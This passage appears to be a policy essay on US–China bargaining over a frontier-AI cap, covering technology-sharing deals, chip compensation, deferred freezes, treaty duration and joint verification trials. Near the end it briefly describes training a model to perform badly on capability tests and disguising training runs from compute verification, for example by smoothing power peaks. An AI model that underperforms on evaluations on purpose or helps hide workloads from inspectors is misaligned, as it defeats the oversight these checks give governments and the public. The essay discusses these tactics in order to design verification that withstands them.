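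Officials may also not believe that the danger is great. In the earlier bargaining example, a leader that put the risk from another year of racing at only 2 per cent would wait that year to gain a point and a half in its share, and a laggard would wait to gain less than one point. Both governments could therefore move slowly for this reason, even if neither is delaying as a strategy.

There is some evidence for this on the American side. Trump named the Justice Department as the main guardrail on AI, and Bessent's September agenda dealt with criminals and terrorists obtaining powerful models, not with humans losing control of them. The secret review of new models shows that officials take some risks seriously, but it mainly covers cyberattacks. Xi speaks of human control more often, though he gives up nothing by doing so while no limit is under discussion.

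American reluctance and doubt about the danger are the best supported of these explanations, and they reinforce each other. A government that thinks it is winning and sees little risk in continuing has no reason to propose a cap. Chinese stalling may become more important if Washington does propose one, because Beijing would then have to respond to specific terms.

### What could show the effect of ready verification?

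The record cannot yet show whether having verification ready would shorten or lengthen the delay. In 2026, inspectors could not check most kinds of cap, and the two governments did not discuss a cap in public. There has therefore been no refusal to attribute to poor verification, and no chance to see whether better tools would reverse one. The three summits in 2026 are also limited evidence, because they all took place within about six months and between the same two presidents.

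Some of what the governments have discussed could produce evidence later. Joint tests of dangerous capabilities, which China has raised, would give both sides practice at measuring what a capability cap would limit, though Bessent's exchange of testing methods would not itself verify anything. Audits would reveal more. If Washington opened American companies to the third-party audits that Chinese state television demanded, and Beijing then refused them for Chinese companies, Dodge and Hochberg's suspicion would look much stronger. Similarly, if China offered to pause and inspectors could confirm that it had, an American government that still refused would have to give a reason other than Bessent's objection.

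## What terms could make signing early better than waiting?

In the earlier bargaining example, a laggard that is closing the gap would sign today for 38 points, 8 more than it would get from an even split, and the leader could offer that much and still have reason to sign. But it is hard to find something worth 8 points that the laggard won't take and then race anyway, and that the leader will keep providing once the laggard has stopped racing.

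Under a common ceiling the leader gains by waiting, so the laggard would have to compensate it for signing early. China could accept a chip ratio that preserved the American hardware advantage, or promise secure supplies of minerals. Mineral supplies were already a point of friction before the Shenzhen summit, according to IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026). Most proposals, though, concern what the leader could offer.

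### Sharing technology instead of paying

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares knowledge with a laggard that stops racing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. The paper is a preliminary draft, and no later version appears to be public.

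In the model, two states compete to reach transformative AI, a breakthrough that decides the contest. In each period, each state chooses whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν, and each discovery at the frontier has a probability θ of being the breakthrough. From then on, the winner gains τ in every period and the loser loses κ. Each lesser discovery is worth α per period to a state that has it alone, or α/2 to each state once both have it. Research also causes accidents, which harm both states.

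Under the sharing deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both return to racing permanently. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets a growing stock of tested knowledge without doing the research itself, and both have fewer accidents.

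Money often works less well than sharing. While the laggard takes payments and does no research, the leader pulls further ahead. Eventually the laggard is so far behind that it would not race even without the money, so the leader has no more reason to pay. The laggard expects this and would start racing just before that point. The leader expects that in turn and would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies back to the first payment, so they never make the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can keep it and race. Sharing avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough that its threat to resume the race is believable.

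Payments break down in this way when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off. When discoveries are slow, payments can last long enough to satisfy the laggard, and they sometimes work where sharing does not.

### Why the gap may have to be the right size

As the gap between the leader and the laggard grows, the laggard becomes more willing to make a sharing deal and the leader less so. A laggard close behind has a good chance of winning the race, while a leader far in front will probably win without giving anything away. Stafford and Trager find that when the stakes are high and lesser discoveries are moderately valuable, both sides are willing to make a deal only if the gap is moderate, which they call the Goldilocks effect.

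In one of their examples, ν is 0.4 and θ is 0.1, so the leader would reach the breakthrough after 25 periods on average. The payoff is 1 per period for winning and −4 for losing. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race. If it is two behind, both accept the deal, and if it is three or more behind, the leader refuses. If the payoff for losing is −1 instead, the laggard would accept the deal at any distance, but the leader always refuses because it has too little to fear from a race.

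The effect of the gap between the two states depends on the value of lesser discoveries. If these are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops racing even without a deal. If they are worth a great deal, both states race regardless of the gap.

A government that stalls could therefore miss the range in which this deal is possible. If the gap narrows to one discovery, the laggard will no longer want the deal, and if it widens to three, the leader will no longer offer it. The model measures the gap in discoveries, so we can't use it to determine whether an eight-month gap is inside the range.

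The deal also leaves the leader free to build transformative AI, so it would not satisfy anyone who wants both countries to stop. China would have to accept permanent second place, which Salib and others think it would refuse to do.

If a cap also stopped the leader, the leader would make no new discoveries to replace the ones it shared, and the gap would shrink. Under Gan's simplest formula, giving one month of progress to a laggard six months behind would cut its catch-up time from 12 months to about 11. The leader might do better to share medical applications or safety methods, if that wouldn't reveal how to build stronger general models.

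Each side would also want to check on the other. When the laggard can do research in secret, Stafford and Trager find that the deal can still hold if the breakthrough is distant or accidents are likely, since an accident would expose its secret research. When the leader can hide its discoveries, it can share one on a fixed schedule, but a run of bad luck could leave it with nothing new to share, which would look the same as cheating. Stafford and Trager study the two kinds of secrecy separately, whereas the United States and China could both hide what they were doing.

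Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons, but countries without the bomb objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of these countries could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers added a promise to share civilian nuclear technology, and the United Nations General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Stafford and Trager argue that these countries were close enough to the bomb to be worth winning over, but not so close that they preferred building one to accepting the deal.

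This is good evidence that offering technology can help persuade weaker states to accept restraint, though some of them also had a superpower's protection. It is weaker evidence about China, which is competing for first place. Sharing technology can also backfire. Stafford and Trager cite research finding that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, though joining the treaty makes them less likely to start a weapons programme.

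### Chips, computing and access to models

Washington already controls access to advanced chips and computing that China wants. On 16 November it began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Data centres anywhere in the world will also need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies based in China. Beijing's threat of countermeasures, reported in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026), suggests that it would value relief from these controls highly.

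The possible offers differ in how much China would keep if the agreement failed.

| Offer to China | What the two sides would have to check | What China would keep if the deal failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips to own | Where the chips are and what they are doing | The chips |
| Computing rented abroad | What Chinese companies train on it | Any models they had trained |
| Use of American models online | Whether Chinese companies are distilling them | Whatever they had copied |
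| Published research methods, as in Plan A | Whether American companies publish everything | The knowledge |

Suppose, in the example, that the leader compensates the laggard with chips worth 8 points, and the deal gives the leader 62 and the laggard 38. If the deal soon collapses, the laggard keeps the chips and the leader can expect 52 from the race instead of 60. A leader that could get 60 by ending the talks today should sign only if it thinks the chance of collapse is below 20 per cent, while one that expects 57 from waiting can accept a chance of up to 50 per cent.

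If the leader could take the compensation back, a collapse would leave it with 60 and it would have no reason to refuse. Rented computing comes closest to this because Washington could cut off access. But China would value it less than chips, since Washington could also cut it off during an unrelated dispute.

Giving the laggard chips as compensation would make the agreement harder to enforce, even while it held. In Gan's model, doubling the laggard's chips would cut its catch-up time from 12 months to about 10. Inspectors could reduce this danger by monitoring how the chips are used, but then the compensation would depend on the same verification as the cap.

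Like McGuire, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that works on innovation policy, would rather tighten the controls. It estimates that the United States has about a ten-to-one advantage in compute, and that closing the gaps in the controls could raise it to well over a hundred to one. Adding measures against distillation might, it thinks, extend the American lead from eight months to more than two years in the best case, which it argues would give Washington more leverage and more time to manage the risks.

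Washington can tighten controls and offer relief as parts of one strategy, because China will make concessions only for relief from controls that hurt. But this leverage may not last, since Chinese companies have had years to follow Yangtze Memory in replacing their American suppliers. If Washington wants to trade its controls for a cap, it may get more for them by negotiating early.

Access to chips and the benefits of AI may be more useful for bringing in other countries than for bringing in China, which makes its own chips and models and so has less to fear from exclusion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members could withhold the best chips from countries that set out to become havens for unregulated computing. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that sharing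 the benefits of AI could attract countries far from the frontier and enlarge the leading countries' markets.

### Signing now and stopping later

Two governments that cannot agree to stop today might still agree now to stop once a stated condition is met. The condition could be that an AI gains a dangerous capability. IFP proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too risky, then moving staff and computing to safer work if companies cross a threshold. One example is an AI that cheaply breaks a widely used encryption system. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute and let AI safety institutes halt development if the risk was unacceptable. Alternatively, a cap could begin when verification tools pass a joint test.

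Deferring the start of a freeze could help when the two governments disagree about the future. In the earlier example, Beijing expected the gap to close and Washington expected it to widen, so no immediate deal could satisfy both. A freeze that began in a year would satisfy both, because Beijing would expect the 60/40 split and Washington would expect the 80/20 split. But one of them would turn out to be wrong and would then have a reason to break the agreement.

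If neither knew who would be ahead, the terms themselves would be less contentious. When the balance is equally likely to shift by 10 points either way, neither side gains on average by waiting. Each might also want protection in case it came second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a way to estimate how much that protection would help. In its model, a moratorium removes the danger of catastrophe without changing who is likely to win in the end. A side prefers a moratorium to racing while its rival holds back if

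C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (its chance of losing) − 1.

Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 1 − W and a catastrophe is worth −C. A victory won by racing is safe with probability s, and racing multiplies a side's odds of winning by e^B.

Suppose that s is 80 per cent, racing doubles the odds, and the leader would otherwise win 70 per cent of the time. If losing is worth −1, the leader prefers a moratorium when a catastrophe is worth −0.5 or less, but the laggard prefers one only when it is worth −2.5 or less. If the agreement compensated whoever came second, so that losing was worth 0, the laggard's threshold would rise to −0.75. Such a promise could appeal to both sides before they knew who would need it, but the winner would have little reason to keep it afterwards unless the other side already held part of the compensation.

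Neither government is that uncertain today about which country will be ahead. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate their research by 2028, and the United States would probably still be ahead if that threshold came so soon. If the cap took effect only once inspectors could verify data-centre computation, perhaps in 2031, the leader would be harder to predict, but the dangerous research might already have happened. A deferred freeze also rewards countries for every advance they make before it starts, and a backdated baseline would only partly solve that.

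Parties can manipulate both kinds of trigger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the best AI gets ahead of safety. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, a leader that gets too far ahead of safety pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either pattern can last. Pausing is harder to sustain if each firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

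A trigger that depended only on released models would reward secrecy. Inspectors would have to test private models too, and a country could still train one to do badly on the test. Scholefield and colleagues add that small changes in how testers phrase their questions can greatly change the results, which would give both governments grounds to dispute them. Testing would also show which country was ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the danger of a race.

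If the cap took effect only after the verification tools passed a test, a country that wanted more time could keep finding faults in them. Negotiators could instead have the cap begin on a fixed date unless both sides agreed that the tools had failed. But a government that distrusted the tools might then refuse to sign.

### How long should the agreement last?

The side that accepts the worse terms loses less if the agreement is temporary. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, an advantage of 1 a year is worth 10 if it lasts for ever and 3.9 if it lasts five years. By Fearon's reasoning, each side then has less reason to hold out for better terms. This effect is weaker if both sides expect the same terms to continue when the agreement is renewed.

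*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a five-year limit on training compute for China and the members of NATO. The limit would apply from the start, and a new organisation would use the five years to work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two more years or end it. A party could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

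Finke bases the notice period on the threat from a country outside the agreement. Such a country might obtain enough chips for a training run as large as the limit allows and start building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice at once could resume in time to stay ahead. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

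| Agreement | Term | Notice needed to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty (1922) | To the end of 1936, then open-ended | Two years |
| START I, on American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons (1991) | 15 years | Six months |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, with an extension of up to 5 | Three months |
| MIRI's draft AI agreement | Unlimited | 12 months, and the country must give up its AI chip clusters |
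| Finke's proposal | Five years, with an extension of two | Four months |

Between the United States and China, four months' notice of withdrawal would give the side that stayed a clear warning. In Gan's main case, a leader that restarted within a month or two would have plenty of time. But the side that left could spend the same four months preparing, and a side that cheated in secret would give no notice.

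Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country that withdrew would have to remove or disable its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision, and other countries could still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms make it very difficult to use the exit clause for a breakout, but they also make signing a much bigger commitment, so a government that expected better terms next year would have more reason to wait.

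Review dates are a gentler option. Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years, while *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes reviewing its threshold at least once a year. In Gan's main case, the pause would fail before a three-year review, even if both sides did the same safety research.

A laggard might sign early if it could ask for better terms at a later review. But a freeze that works would stop it from closing the gap, so it would reach the review no stronger in AI than when it signed. Negotiators could make the offer more valuable to the laggard by writing the better terms into the first agreement, for example as a ceiling that rises after two years unless both governments object, though the leader would then be giving up part of its lead in advance.

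Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to expire will spend its final months preparing to expand. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted the limit to end could also refuse every proposed condition for five years and then refuse to extend the limit. If the parties agreed to relax the limit when AI accidents fell, someone who wanted to keep it could cause accidents on purpose.

### Trying out the tools before agreeing on a cap

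IFP proposes that CAISI and American companies develop verification tools together. They would build test clusters, offer prizes and construct a data centre whose activities outsiders could check. Teams would try to disguise forbidden work, such as training a model while claiming only to answer users' questions. Training usually draws power in large, coordinated peaks, which a meter might detect. An operator might be able to smooth out those peaks, though with some drawbacks.

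IFP proposes only discussion with China for now. The two governments would use their AI dialogue to draw up guidelines for rapid growth in capability. They would also start discussing which verification tools to use and whether to inspect each other or bring in third parties. IFP concedes that foreign governments may distrust tools developed with American government involvement. Ideally those governments would take part in the work or at least see it, but IFP thinks speed probably matters more.

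The two countries could go further and run a joint trial. Each would set up a small cluster of older chips, run public models on it, and let the other's engineers try to work out what the cluster was doing. Neither would have to reveal its best models or the location of its main data centres. Chinese engineers could look for back doors before the design was settled, and American engineers could learn which ways of disguising a workload were hard to detect. The two sides would also find out whether they could agree on what the evidence meant, which they couldn't learn from domestic tests.

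A successful trial might still give too much confidence. IFP acknowledges that a domestic competition cannot reproduce the expertise and effort of a leading intelligence service. Chinese and American agencies could supply that expertise in a joint trial, but each would have good reason to save its best methods for a real agreement.

Trials are easy to accept because they don't limit anyone's AI development, but for the same reason they do little to compensate a side that gains from delay. A laggard that is catching up could take part sincerely, keep advancing during the trials, and still put off signing a freeze once the tools were ready. If the two sides were heading for a common ceiling, the leader would have a reason to prolong the trials.

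The trials could instead take place after signing. If the cap began only when the tools passed, whichever side preferred delay would have a reason to make them fail. A fixed starting date would reduce that incentive, especially if a simpler cap on declared chips took effect on that date when the tools weren't ready. Failure would then change the kind of cap without postponing it. China would still have a reason to sabotage the tools if it expected to do better under the chip cap, and so would the United States if it wanted to avoid a common ceiling. The fallback would therefore have to be about equally unwelcome to both.
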